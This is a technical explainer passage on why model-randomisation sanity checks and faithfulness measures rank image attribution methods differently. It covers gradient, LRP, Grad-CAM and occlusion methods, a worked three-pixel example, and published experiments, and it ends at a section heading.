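# Why randomisation tests and faithfulness measures rank image attribution methods differently

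## Attribution maps and the two tests that disagree

An attribution map is an array that gives each pixel or region of an image a score for its importance to one output of an image classifier. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap over the image and use it for debugging. If a classifier calls a husky a wolf and the highest scores fall on the snow behind the dog, the classifier has probably learned to recognise snow. Dozens of methods compute these maps, and two methods can give quite different maps for the same image and classifier. Anyone who wants to rely on one therefore needs a way to test it.

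Researchers commonly use two kinds of test to evaluate attribution maps. In a model-randomisation test, the evaluator replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. With a faithfulness measure, the evaluator keeps the weights, alters the pixels with the highest scores in the map and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the two on real classifiers and found that they ranked attribution methods very differently. This disagreement is the ranking gap, and it can occur even in a classifier with three input pixels.

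### Outputs and importance

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values $x$ and computes one number for each class it knows. Practitioners call these raw numbers logits, or class scores; $S_c(x)$ stands for the logit of class $c$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

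A map of the logit and a map of the softmax score describe different quantities, even though the top class is the same either way. Suppose two classes have logits 2 and 0, which give the first class a softmax score of 0.88. If brightening a pixel adds 3 to both logits, the first class's logit rises to 5 but its softmax score stays at 0.88, so the pixel matters only to the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with logits because one can also raise a softmax score by lowering the other classes' logits, and most later methods start from the logit too.

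Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define attribution scores as measuring how much each feature's value contributed to the prediction, but acknowledge that this definition does not determine a unique set of scores. An image with $d$ pixels has $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit. In practice, people fall back on the causal intuition that removing an important pixel should change $S_c$ a lot.

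Even that leaves two readings, which Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate with an example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose a linear model predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and someone has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The next dollar should go into the second investment, which returns about ten times as much per dollar. But the first investment accounts for \$105,000 of the predicted \$115,000. The two rankings are opposite, though each is correct for its own question. Ancona and colleagues call scores local if they answer the next-dollar question and global if they divide up the total.

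### Gradient-based attribution

Gradient-based methods build on the true derivative of the output with respect to the input. The plainest of them is the gradient itself:

$$M_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $M_i$ is the map's score for pixel $i$, which measures how fast the logit changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, where pixels can be ranked by the size of their weights. A deep network is also roughly linear near any particular image, with the gradient as its weights. They kept only the gradient's magnitude and, for a colour image, took the largest value among the three colour channels.

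Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, $M_i = x_i \cdot \partial S_c(x)/\partial x_i$. The idea comes from linear models, which people routinely debug by looking at coefficient times feature value, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For images, it has unwanted side effects. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a pixel with value 0 always scores 0, so if black is coded as 0 and a classifier correctly finds a black ball on a white background, the map won't show the ball. A sharp edge in the photograph can also appear in the map when the gradient has no edge there.

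Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, to the actual image:

$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients is meant to handle outputs that have flattened out. Take the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, a standard function in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, as though the input had no effect on the output. But the derivative is 1 for half the distance from 0 to 2, so Integrated Gradients gives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full change in output. The scores always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

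SmoothGrad deals with a different nuisance, which is that the derivative can jump about between images that look identical to a person. Smilkov and colleagues add random Gaussian noise $g_k$ to the image $n$ times and average the resulting gradients:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x + g_k)}{\partial x_i}$$

They saw little further change in the maps beyond about 50 noisy copies.

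### Modified backpropagation and Grad-CAM

A backward pass computes a network's derivatives by carrying a signal from the output back through the layers to the pixels. Modified backpropagation methods change the rules of this pass.

Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), also blocks the signal wherever it is negative. Suppose three ReLUs had inputs 1, 4 and −2, and the signals arriving from above are 2, −3 and 1. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 2, −3 and 0, while Guided Backpropagation passes on 2, 0 and 0. The maps are sharp, but the method discards evidence against the class at every ReLU, and Springenberg and colleagues say that the result is not a true gradient.

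Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes down shares of the output. The logit starts as the "relevance" of the output unit, and each unit $j$ then divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

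where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from $i$ to $j$. A unit with relevance 8 whose two inputs contributed 3 and 1 hands down 6 and 2. LRP comes in several variants, and they are not interchangeable. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator so that it cannot get too close to zero; the γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Ancona and colleagues proved that when ReLUs are a network's only nonlinearities and ε is negligible, ε-LRP is the same thing as gradient × input. So a test result for "LRP" means little until one knows which rule the evaluator applied at which layer.

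Grad-CAM fits neither family neatly. It uses true derivatives, but it takes them with respect to an inner layer instead of the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and the responses of filter $k$ form a grid, its feature map $F^k$. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the logit over each feature map in the last convolutional layer to get a weight $\alpha_k$. They then add up the weighted feature maps and keep the positive part:

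$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F^k_{uv}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of grid positions. In the widely used VGG network, the grid is only 14 by 14, so Grad-CAM produces a coarse map that the evaluator stretches to cover the image.

### Perturbation-based attribution

Perturbation-based methods do without the backward pass. They alter the input, run the classifier again and record how the output responds. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one patch $p$ of the image at a time and scores it by the drop:

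$$M_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ replaced})$$

Covering patches of an image is a very direct way to measure attribution, but it is slow, and the result depends on the patch size. When Ancona and colleagues covered an image with grey squares of various sizes, the map concentrated on the main subject only for the larger squares.

RISE covers many places at once. It draws $N$ random masks $z^{(n)}$, in which each pixel is visible (1) with probability $p$ and hidden (0) otherwise, and gives a pixel the average output over the masks that left it visible:

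$$M_i = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S_c\big(x \text{ masked by } z^{(n)}\big)\, z_i^{(n)}$$

Occlusion and RISE are already close in spirit to a faithfulness measure, since in both cases someone removes pixels and watches the output.

### What the two tests measure

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the model-randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to find out whether a map depends on what the classifier has learned. They reasoned that a classifier stores what it learns in its weights, so a map meant for debugging has to be sensitive to them. A method that gives much the same map for a trained network and an untrained one of the same architecture is unlikely to help anyone find a fault in the training. The test checks only whether maps depend on the weights, so a method can pass by giving completely different maps for the two networks, even if both maps are wrong.

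Faithfulness measures test whether a map predicts the effect of altering pixels. For the deletion score, the evaluator removes the highest-scored pixels first and takes the area under the curve of outputs, where lower is better. For the insertion score, the evaluator restores the highest-scored pixels first to an emptied image, and higher is better. Both scores need a replacement rule, which determines what fills the place of a removed pixel (zero, a blur, noise or invented background). Many papers call this the baseline, a term also used for the starting image of Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such measurements, since an output may fall simply because the network has never seen an image with holes in it.

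Binder and colleagues regard the two tests as complementary, because one progressively randomises the model and the other the data. Both tests also create unnatural conditions, since the first uses partly randomised networks and the second uses damaged images.

The randomisation test needs a number for how alike two maps are, and a common choice is Spearman's rank correlation. It ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only their order. Rank the $n$ pixels within each map, let $d_i$ be the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks, and, provided there are no ties,

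$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated orders. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In a randomisation test, low values are good. The result also depends on whether the evaluator first takes absolute values, which treats strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it as equally important. Adebayo and colleagues report the correlation both ways.

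### The gap in three pixels

For example, a classifier might have three input pixels and one linear output, $S(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$. If the image is $x = (4, 1, 2)$ and the learned weights are $w = (1, 3, 1.25)$, the output is $4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5$.

The gradient of a linear function is its weights, so the gradient map is $(1, 3, 1.25)$ and ranks pixel 2 first, then pixel 3, then pixel 1. Gradient × input gives $(4, 3, 2.5)$ and ranks pixel 1 first, then 2, then 3.

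Several other methods give one of these two maps, or at least the same pixel ranking. Adebayo and colleagues show that SmoothGrad also returns the weights on a linear classifier, because averaging a constant gradient leaves it unchanged. A proof by Ancona and colleagues implies that Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP and one-pixel occlusion all return $x_iw_i$ when there is no bias term and the baseline is zero. If RISE hides pixels independently and replaces them with zero, it gives, on average, $p\,S(x) + (1-p)\,x_iw_i$, which ranks the pixels in the same order as $x_iw_i$. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM have no counterpart here, because the model has no ReLUs and no convolutional layer.

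To compute the deletion score, we remove pixels in each map's order by setting them to zero. We use the mean of the four outputs as the area under the curve.

| Pixels removed | Output, gradient × input order (1, 2, 3) | Output, gradient order (2, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| One | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 |
| Two | 5.5 − 3 = 2.5 | 6.5 − 2.5 = 4.0 |
| Three | 2.5 − 2.5 = 0 | 4.0 − 4 = 0 |
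| Mean | 17.5 / 4 = 4.375 | 20 / 4 = 5.0 |

Lower is better, so gradient × input wins. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers this output by exactly $x_iw_i$, whichever other pixels are already zero. Gradient × input sorts the pixels by $x_iw_i$, so no other order lowers the curve faster. This result depends on the evaluator replacing pixels with zero, the same baseline that gradient × input implicitly uses.

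We randomise the model by replacing $w$ with $(2, -1.5, 0.5)$ and keep the image unchanged. The gradient map becomes $(2, -1.5, 0.5)$ and the gradient × input map becomes $(8, -1.5, 1)$. The table lists absolute scores with ranks in brackets, where 3 is the highest.

| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, before | 1 (1) | 3 (3) | 1.25 (2) |
| Gradient, after | 2 (3) | 1.5 (2) | 0.5 (1) |
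| Gradient × input, before | 4 (3) | 3 (2) | 2.5 (1) |
| Gradient × input, after | 8 (3) | 1.5 (2) | 1 (1) |

For the gradient the rank differences are −2, 1 and 1, their squares sum to 6, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{3 \times 8} = -0.5$$

For gradient × input, every difference is 0 and $\rho = 1$. The pixels keep the same order in the absolute map even though the weights are entirely different and pixel 2 now counts against the class instead of for it. The gradient does much better than gradient × input on this test.

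Keeping the signs softens the result without reversing it: the correlations become −1 for the gradient and 0.5 for gradient × input.

The image causes both outcomes. *Robust Explainability*, a 2021 tutorial, describes the input factor in gradient × input as a "model-independent filter", and here the filter is $(4, 1, 2)$ before and after randomisation. Pixel 1's factor is four times pixel 2's and twice pixel 3's, so new weights have to offset those ratios to change the order. The same factor makes the map right about deletion, because removing a bright pixel takes more away from the sum than removing a dim one.

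The numbers in this example exaggerate the effect. If the new weights were drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, pixel 1 would still outrank pixel 2 in the absolute gradient × input map about 84% of the time and pixel 3 about 70% of the time. The average correlation with the original map would be roughly 0.27, against 0 for the gradient, which is a real difference but much smaller than 1.0 against −0.5. The three-pixel example illustrates the gap but does not prove anything about deep networks, where the effect of removing one pixel depends on which others remain and most of these methods no longer give the same results.

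### Why the choice of test matters

An evaluator who used only the randomisation test on the three-pixel classifier would reject gradient × input, even though its scores are exactly the amounts that the pixels add to the output. Using only the deletion score would lead them to reject the gradient, which correctly gives the effect of a small change to each pixel.

Adebayo and colleagues wrote that one can "safely reject" a method whose maps stay the same under a change that matters for the task at hand, although they hoped readers would not take their results as a verdict on existing methods. The qualification about the task is often overlooked. Binder and colleagues complain that people often overestimate the randomisation test and treat it as the sole criterion for keeping or discarding a method. The methods at risk of being discarded include Guided Backpropagation and LRP, which both clearly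 beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on faithfulness in Binder and colleagues' experiments.

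## Running the model-randomisation test

To run the model-randomisation test, an evaluator needs a trained classifier, a copy of it to damage and a set of images. Adebayo and colleagues begin at the top of the network, the end nearest the output, and work down:

1. Compute the attribution map of an image for one class on the trained network, and keep it as the reference.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers.
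3. Compute the map again for the same image and the same class.
4. Put the two maps on a common scale.
5. Measure how alike they are.
6. Randomise the next layer down, leave the layers above it random, and repeat steps 3 to 5. Stop after the first layer.

The evaluator then averages over images and plots similarity against the number of randomised layers. The class should stay fixed in step 3. A randomised network will usually score some other class highest, and a map for that class would differ from the reference partly because it explains a different class's score.

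Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write the result of each round as

$$q_l = \rho(M, \hat{M}_l)$$

where $M$ is the reference map, $\hat{M}_l$ is the map after randomising every layer from the top down to layer $l$, and $\rho$ is some measure of similarity. A value of 1 means that the map did not change.

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures to compare maps. Two are Spearman's rank correlation with and without absolute values. The third is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of the scores in two maps patch by patch. The fourth divides each map into small cells, counts the directions in which edges run in each cell (a "histogram of oriented gradients", or HOG) and correlates the counts. To find out what values the measures give for unrelated maps, they compared gradient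 maps of 50 photographs with Gaussian noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

### Which layers to randomise

The procedure above is top-down randomisation, which Adebayo and colleagues call cascading. Layers stay randomised from one stage to the next, so if a map changes at the fifth stage, the evaluator can't tell whether randomising the fifth layer would change it alone or only in combination with the other four. Independent randomisation tests each layer separately, with the evaluator randomising one layer, computing the map and restoring the layer before moving on to the next. Adebayo and colleagues tried both and got much the same results.

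Bottom-up randomisation starts from the layer nearest the pixels. Hedström and colleagues prefer it because, in the top-down order, the lower layers still pass learned features up to the random ones. They also found that the order affects how attribution methods rank. Full randomisation takes less computation because it compares only two maps per image, one from the trained network and one from an entirely random network, but it can't show which layers a map depends on.

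Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating attribution maps, offers the top-down, bottom-up and independent modes. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), for example, reports all three. Its mask-based maps lost their structure after a single layer was randomised, whether randomisation began at the top or the bottom.

### The shuffled-label test

Adebayo and colleagues also proposed a companion test that randomises the training data. The evaluator shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trains a second network of the same architecture on the shuffled data. Large networks can memorise such labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training set, but its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The evaluator then computes maps for the same test images on both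 networks and compares the maps as before.

Training has shaped the shuffled-label network's weights, so it is a less artificial comparison than a network with random weights, but it lacks any real connection between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a scan's map stays the same when the network is trained on those diagnoses, the map can't have explained how the scan relates to the correct one. However, the evaluator has to train another network for this test, and they ran it only on small networks.

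### What Adebayo and colleagues found

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" mainly tested Inception v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It randomised the network block by block in 17 stages, including the biases and the batch-normalisation variables, which rescale activations inside the network. It also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

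The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed on any network or dataset. Nor did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel by a Guided Backpropagation map. Perhaps the most worrying example is a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Adebayo and colleagues computed Guided Backpropagation maps for it before and after randomising all its weights. The two maps are practically indistinguishable, so a radiologist could not tell from the second one that the network behind it had learned nothing.

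How can a map look sensible without any learned weights? Adebayo and colleagues answer with a network small enough to work out by hand. It slides one 3 × 3 filter with weights $w_{uv}$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i,j)$ is on and 0 if it is off. The derivative for a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{u,v\,\in\,\{-1,0,1\}} w_{uv}\, a_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

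In a patch of even sky, the nine ReLUs around a pixel are all on or all off, so the derivative is the same across the patch. At the edge of a roof, some are on and others off, and the derivative is different. The map therefore traces edges whether the filter is trained or random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in stacks of convolutional layers, but they don't prove it.

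Integrated Gradients and gradient × input fell in between. With Inception v3, their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomised, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG scores stayed high. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The shuffled-label test produced similar results. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Many signs flipped in the gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps, but the digit was still visible, and an analyst could easily have mistaken these maps for those of a properly trained network.

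Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 were among those that changed least as measured by SSIM, very close to those of the two guided methods. This does not fit the summary that Grad-CAM passes and Guided Backpropagation fails, because an evaluator who had used only SSIM would have failed all three methods.

### Absolute values and shared zeros

The conflicting scores for Integrated Gradients had already caused an argument. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had reported that random networks give maps much like those of trained ones, both by eye and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, defended it in *A Note about*. They attributed this result to two choices in the analysis and checked both on 50 MNIST digits.

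The first choice was to take absolute values. Without them, the correlation between the original and randomised Integrated Gradients maps fell to 0.0. The three-pixel classifier of the previous section behaves in the same way, if less dramatically. Its gradient × input maps, $(4, 3, 2.5)$ before randomisation and $(8, -1.5, 1)$ after, had an absolute correlation of 1. With the signs kept, the ranks go from 3, 2, 1 to 3, 1, 2, the squared differences sum to 2, and

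$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3 \times 8} = 0.5$$

Even the 0.5 depends partly on which random weights were drawn. If the new weights had been the negatives of those drawn, $(-2, 1.5, -0.5)$, the map would have been $(-8, 1.5, -1)$ and the signed correlation −0.5, but the absolute correlation would still have been 1.

This symmetry holds for deep networks too. Reversing the sign of every new weight in the top layer reverses the effect of every pixel on the logit, and so reverses the order of the pixels in a signed map from the gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. If the evaluator draws the new weights from a distribution symmetric about zero, both versions are equally likely. The signed correlation must then average zero from the first stage, when every layer below the top one is still intact. This is consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' plot for Inception v3, where the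 signed curves of these three methods coincide. A signed correlation of zero is therefore weak evidence for any of them. It confirms that the map responds to the sign of the top weights, but the average would be the same whether or not the map depended on the lower layers.

Sundararajan and Taly's second complaint concerned black pixels. Integrated Gradients gives a score of exactly zero to any pixel that equals the baseline, whatever the network. With a black baseline, this covers nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. In an absolute map these pixels all tie for last place, both before and after randomisation, and the ties alone push the correlation up. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps and the remaining positive scores are completely unrelated. If tied pixels share their average rank, the correlation of the ranks in a large image is

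$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

If two unrelated sets of scores are zero at the same pixels, the expected rank correlation between their absolute values is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. The near-perfect correlation in the workshop paper is therefore about what two such sets would give. Keeping the signs means the zeros raise the correlation less, because they rank between the negative and positive scores.

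When Sundararajan and Taly took absolute values and excluded black pixels, the correlation fell sharply after the first stage, then levelled off at around 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the Integrated Gradients formula, which is the same for both networks. Multiplying an image by two unrelated random vectors and comparing the products gave an average correlation of 0.424. The absolute correlation of about 0.27 in the three-pixel classifier under Gaussian weights has the same cause. For any method that multiplies by the input, an evaluator can compute this baseline correlation in seconds, and it is a better reference point than zero for the method's result.

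Sundararajan and Taly argued only that the workshop paper had failed to show that Integrated Gradients is untrustworthy. They did not claim that the method is trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues accepted the criticism, so *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports the correlation both ways.

Whether to compare signed or absolute scores depends on how people will use the map. If a program uses the signed scores, the signed comparison is the relevant one. But if an analyst is going to look at a heatmap of absolute values, it is a problem that the bird is still visible, even if the signed correlation is zero. Sundararajan and Taly prefer to change the heatmap by drawing positive and negative scores in separate colours. In their MNIST examples, parts of a digit then visibly flip from one colour to the other as the network's weights are randomised.

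### Scaling the maps

The size of the scores varies widely between methods and between networks, so evaluators rescale the maps before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't affect rank correlation, but it does affect SSIM, because the SSIM formula contains constants chosen for a certain range of values.

Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to lie between −1 and 1 by dividing it by its largest absolute value. They noted that, after this scaling, the scores of an Integrated Gradients map no longer add up to the change in output. The unscaled sum is informative in the randomisation test, because Sundararajan and Taly saw it shrink towards zero as the network's trained weights were randomised.

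Binder and colleagues object for a different reason, which is that the maximum is an unstable statistic. It depends on a single pixel, and an extreme one. If the scores were draws from a normal distribution, the average score would settle down as the image got larger, but the maximum would keep growing. They divide instead by the square root of the map's second moment, the average of its squared scores:

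$$\tilde{M}_i = \frac{M_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} M_j^2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels. Every map then has an average squared score of 1, and the signs survive.

For example, a map might have 10,000 pixels, with one outlier score of 10 and every other score either 1 or −1. If randomisation doubles the outlier to 20 and changes nothing else, scaling by the maximum turns a score of 1 into 0.1 before randomisation and 0.05 after, so the scores of the other 9,999 pixels appear to halve. With second-moment scaling, the same score goes from 0.995 to 0.981.

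The standard deviation is more familiar, but it measures distance from the map's mean, which has no special meaning in most attribution maps. Zero is a more meaningful reference point because it stands for a pixel that contributes nothing. Second-moment scaling doesn't fix the similarity measures' other weakness, which is that they tend to give noisy maps better scores.

### Changing the model, the task or the initialisation

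Results from one network may not carry over to another. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reruns the test on two pretrained convolutional classifiers (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a pretrained vision transformer classifier (ViT-B/16). For some of the methods, the table gives the absolute rank correlation between maps before and after full randomisation, averaged over 565 photographs. KernelSHAP is a perturbation-based method that divides the image into patches of similar colour, hides different combinations of them and estimates what each patch contributes.

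| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |
| LRP, γ-rule | 0.092 | 0.254 | 0.027 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.020 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | constant map | 0.131 |

The gradient does well on all three networks, as does Grad-CAM on the two convolutional ones. The order below them varies by network. Integrated Gradients ranks well above ε-LRP on VGG-16 but below it on the other two. KernelSHAP appears to do very well on VGG-16 by rank correlation, but its HOG similarity there is high (0.868) because its patches come from the image and their outlines appear in the map regardless of the weights. On ResNet-50, hiding patches did not change the random network's output, so KernelSHAP's map was blank.

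"Full" randomisation also doesn't always include every parameter. In this rerun, the normalisation layers and part of the transformer's attention mechanism kept their trained values, whereas Adebayo and colleagues randomised everything, including batch normalisation. Evaluators who compare numbers across papers should first check which parameters were randomised.

A network's architecture can change what an attribution method computes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the test on three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed, using 15 detections. Guided Backpropagation got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD512 and only 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for Guided Backpropagation to modify, so the method returns roughly the plain gradient.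 On Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced maps with a checkerboard pattern, which also inflated SSIM. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the attribution method. Their sample is small and the scoring subjective, but the missing ReLUs are a solid reason not to assume that a result for Guided Backpropagation on one architecture holds on another.

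The task also matters. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared an Inception image classifier with BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They ran Integrated Gradients on both models, with and without the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$.

On images, the version without the input factor looked random from the third stage of top-down randomisation, while the full version still showed the object. SSIM was about half as high without the factor as with it. This is fairly direct evidence that multiplying by the input, not the averaged gradient, keeps the picture recognisable. Signed rank correlation was near zero for both versions after the first stage, as expected from the symmetry argument, so it would not have revealed the difference.

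On text, both versions changed at once, and the median similarity to the original was close to zero. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues add up the scores over that list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, which removes most of the pattern that the input factor contributes. The same method would therefore fail an absolute comparison on photographs but pass one on film reviews. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* makes the related argument that the tasks in the original experiments confounded the conclusions.

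Kokhlikyan and colleagues drew the new weights using Xavier initialisation, a common scheme that sets the spread of the weights according to the size of each layer. Randomising the image classifier made its output vary much more sharply with the input. Infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of small changes to the input, rose from 0.0001 to nearly 18,000 at its worst for Integrated Gradients without the input factor. They think that the randomised model's gradients are noisy and that the numerical integral behind Integrated Gradients becomes inaccurate. If so, some of the change in the map is numerical error, which an evaluator could reduce by using more integration steps. They warn that this behaviour depends on the initialisation, but they tested only one scheme.

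### What a failed test rules out

Adebayo and colleagues describe the test as a search for invariances, meaning changes to the model or data that leave a map unchanged. Every method has some, and whether an invariance is harmful depends on the task. A map that ignores the learned weights can't help with debugging the model, finding outliers in the training data, or explaining what the model has learned about how images relate to labels. It may still provide information about the architecture, since convolutional networks with random weights already extract useful features from images. Adebayo and colleagues would accept such a method only for tasks where knowledge of the architecture is enough.

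This claim is about whether methods suit certain tasks, not how they rank. Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for how much a map has to change, and it doesn't follow from their argument that a method whose similarity falls to 0.1 is better than one that stops at 0.3. People have nevertheless read the paper as ranking methods. Hedström and colleagues, for instance, read it as recommending gradient-based methods over modified backpropagation, and as treating a faster fall in similarity as a sign of a more faithful method. This reading has some basis, because the paper sorts methods into those that pass and those that fail, and presents the test as a way to assess the quality of explanations as well as their scope.

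Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the weights change, but would use the similarity score only to decide whether it changes at all. Used this way, the test rules out very few methods. Hedström and colleagues tried ten methods, including Guided Backpropagation, on image classifiers of various sizes, and all ten changed at least somewhat. Rejecting Guided Backpropagation therefore requires judging that its maps change too little for the purpose, which is easy with the bone X-rays but may be harder in other cases.

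Passing the test is even easier to over-interpret. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) built a transformer-like classifier that produces its own attribution maps, and ran top-down randomisation on it. The absolute rank correlation dropped below 0.5 once the final layer was randomised, and stayed low. They took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The drop supports the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights. Testing the stronger conclusion requires altering the highlighted regions and measuring how the output changes, which they also did, using insertion and deletion scores.

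## Running deletion, insertion and occlusion tests

Running a faithfulness measure requires the trained classifier, a set of images and an attribution map for each image. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out a general protocol called region perturbation in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. Later protocols mostly keep its structure and change the settings, but changing even one setting can change which attribution method scores best.

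### Region perturbation

Samek and colleagues ran region perturbation as follows:

1. Compute the map for the class that the network predicts.
2. Divide the image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and sort them by score, highest first.
3. Replace every pixel in the first region with a random colour and record the output for the class.
4. Leave that region damaged and do the same to the next one. Stop after 100 regions.
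5. Repeat the process ten times with new random colours, then average over the repeats and over all images.

Each region covers 0.157% of the image, so the test alters only 15.7% of it. The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big(S_c(x^{(0)}) - S_c(x^{(k)})\big)\Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. A higher AOPC is better. For a single image, AOPC is the original output minus the average height of the curve, so it ranks maps in the same order as the deletion score. In the three-pixel classifier of the first section, gradient × input gets 9.5 − 4.375 = 5.125 and the gradient gets 9.5 − 5.0 = 4.5.

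Samek and colleagues compared three methods on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP did best on all three. Deconvolution, a modified backpropagation method that blocks negative signals at every ReLU, came second, and the gradient came last. Several members of the team had helped invent LRP, although nothing in the protocol obviously favours it. On one dataset, removing regions in the gradient's order did less damage than removing them in random order. The network had been trained on a different collection of photographs, and Samek and colleagues suspect that its derivatives were unreliable on unfamiliar images.

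### Deletion and insertion curves

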